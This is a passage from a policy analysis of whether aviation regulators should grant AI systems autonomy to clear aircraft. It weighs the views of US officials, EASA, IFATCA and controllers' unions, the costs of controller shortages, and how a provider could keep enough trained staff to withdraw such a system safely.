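### The case for and against going this far

The US government opposes giving AI this authority. *Duffy: AI Will Assist, Not Replace, Air Traffic Controllers* (Ryan, 2026) reports a speech in which Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised "a slow roll into the airspace". AI would give controllers information, for example about routes around bad weather. The words "not replace" come from the headline, but Duffy had already said "hell no" in April when asked about having AI manage the airspace instead of a controller, according to CBS News' *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*. He was speaking a month after a deadly collision at LaGuardia Airport in New York, and he wanted to give controllers more tools because people make mistakes.

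Human error is a good reason to want better tools, but it would be an equally good reason to give a system autonomy if it made fewer errors than people. Duffy did not say what evidence would change his mind. His answer is a political commitment, and a later secretary could drop it without new evidence about safety.

EASA calls its approach human-centred, which sounds similar but leaves more room for automation. In its conference paper, the agency says that introducing AI must not lower safety expectations and that merely putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. It wants authorities to ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions. Yet its scale includes level 3B, where nobody supervises the system. EASA's approach therefore sets demands on how developers design and oversee a system, but does not reserve every clearance for a person.

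The international controllers' federation, IFATCA, reserves the decision for controllers. It argues that people must stay in the system to deal with situations its designers never anticipated, and warns that digitalisation causes control to be "progressively and irreversibly lost". IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group (JCHMS WG)* (2026) objects to designs that automate routine work and leave people the rare, complex cases. The working group suspects that researchers expect too much of AI in separating aircraft, and sees more promise in prediction and in processing speech and images.

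The American controllers' union is more welcoming, at least towards planning tools. Its president, Nick Daniels, said they could be "force multipliers" and would not compete with controllers (KALW, 2026). He has also stressed that humans will continue to separate aircraft.

Controllers have jobs to protect, but the evidence on imperfect conflict-detection aids supports their worry about having people only supervise. Their preferred arrangement, in which software recommends and controllers decide, has problems too. In NASA's 2012 simulation, most losses of separation occurred at the level of automation that worked this way. IFATCA's policy would also exclude a system even if it had proved much safer than people in both ordinary traffic and emergencies. The federation's argument that the change would be hard to undo is stronger.

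Some researchers want regulators to start preparing now for more automation. Marc Thomas of NATS told Karp and Iannotta that the Bluebird team wants to keep "an eye on pushing the regulation for higher levels of automation", because otherwise it may never happen. The request is modest, since the Turing Institute accepts that an autonomous controller "would rightly take a very long time to regulate", and the partners plan to turn to decision support after their shadow trial. Starting early makes sense whichever side is right, because a fair comparison needs years of recordings of controllers who do not yet rely on the software, and a provider can't collect those afterwards.

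### What refusal costs

Refusing permission leaves the present service in place, along with its staff shortages. In NPR's *'We can do better,' FAA head says* (2026), FAA administrator Bryan Bedford says the agency is short of controllers and plans to hire thousands more. In January 2026 the Government Accountability Office noted that controller hiring and certification had not kept pace with air travel. Controllers who spoke to NPR (2025) complained of gruelling schedules, stagnating pay and difficulty getting time off, none of which new equipment would fix. In Britain, NATS expects jet traffic to grow by 2% a year and fears its workforce may not keep up.

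A provider that is short of staff can overwork its controllers or limit traffic. Tired controllers make more mistakes, so refusing to approve an AI system can also lead to deaths if the system is safer than the controllers who would otherwise be on duty.

However, the specimen permission would not ease the shortage of controllers, because it still requires one controller for the sector, the same number as now. A provider saves staff only when one person supervises several sectors or nobody supervises at all, and those arrangements have the least evidence to support them. Fatigue is a somewhat better argument for the early stages, because software can detect a conflict that a tired controller has missed. But it can do that by giving advice, which requires no legal autonomy.

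Other measures could reduce the strain on controllers. A working paper for the ICAO Assembly proposes studying how AI could help manage controllers' fatigue, with pilot projects and staff participation. The FAA hopes SMART will reduce workload by planning traffic further ahead, according to Daleo's *FAA Developing ATC Tech to Predict the Future*. Sceptics quoted in OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) doubt that SMART's technology can scale up from airline dispatching to the whole country. Better rosters and pay would help too. All of this would take time, and training a controller takes years. But an AI system would also need years of trials, so the regulator should compare it with what these measures could achieve in the same time.

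### Getting the controllers back

Suppose a provider employs 100 controllers, of whom 6% leave each year. It introduces an AI system and stops hiring, and after five years it has 73 controllers. Then a serious fault appears and the regulator withdraws the permission. The provider starts training again, but the first ten recruits don't qualify until the end of the second year, with ten more qualifying each year after that. If controllers keep leaving at the same rate, the provider needs about seven years to get back to 100. It could take longer, because some of the people who left were instructors.

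During those years the provider would have to cut traffic or overwork its remaining staff. IFATCA holds that if a new system has eroded controllers' skills and then fails, the provider should reduce traffic to a level they can handle. That is the right rule, but a regulator that knew withdrawing the permission would ground a quarter of all flights might hesitate to do so even when it should, and the threat of suspension would then lose much of its force.

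The provider can avoid most of this by using the system to absorb growth instead of shrinking its staff. If traffic grows by 2% a year, the same number of controllers will be responsible for 22% more flights after ten years. Losing the system would then mean cutting traffic by about 18%, back to what that number of controllers used to handle. The cut would hurt airlines and passengers, but the provider could make it within days if its controllers had kept in practice.

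For any stage at which one person covers several sectors, a regulator could require the provider to employ enough controllers with current endorsements to handle four-fifths of normal traffic without the system. The provider would have to prove it could do this by switching the system off for one week a year.
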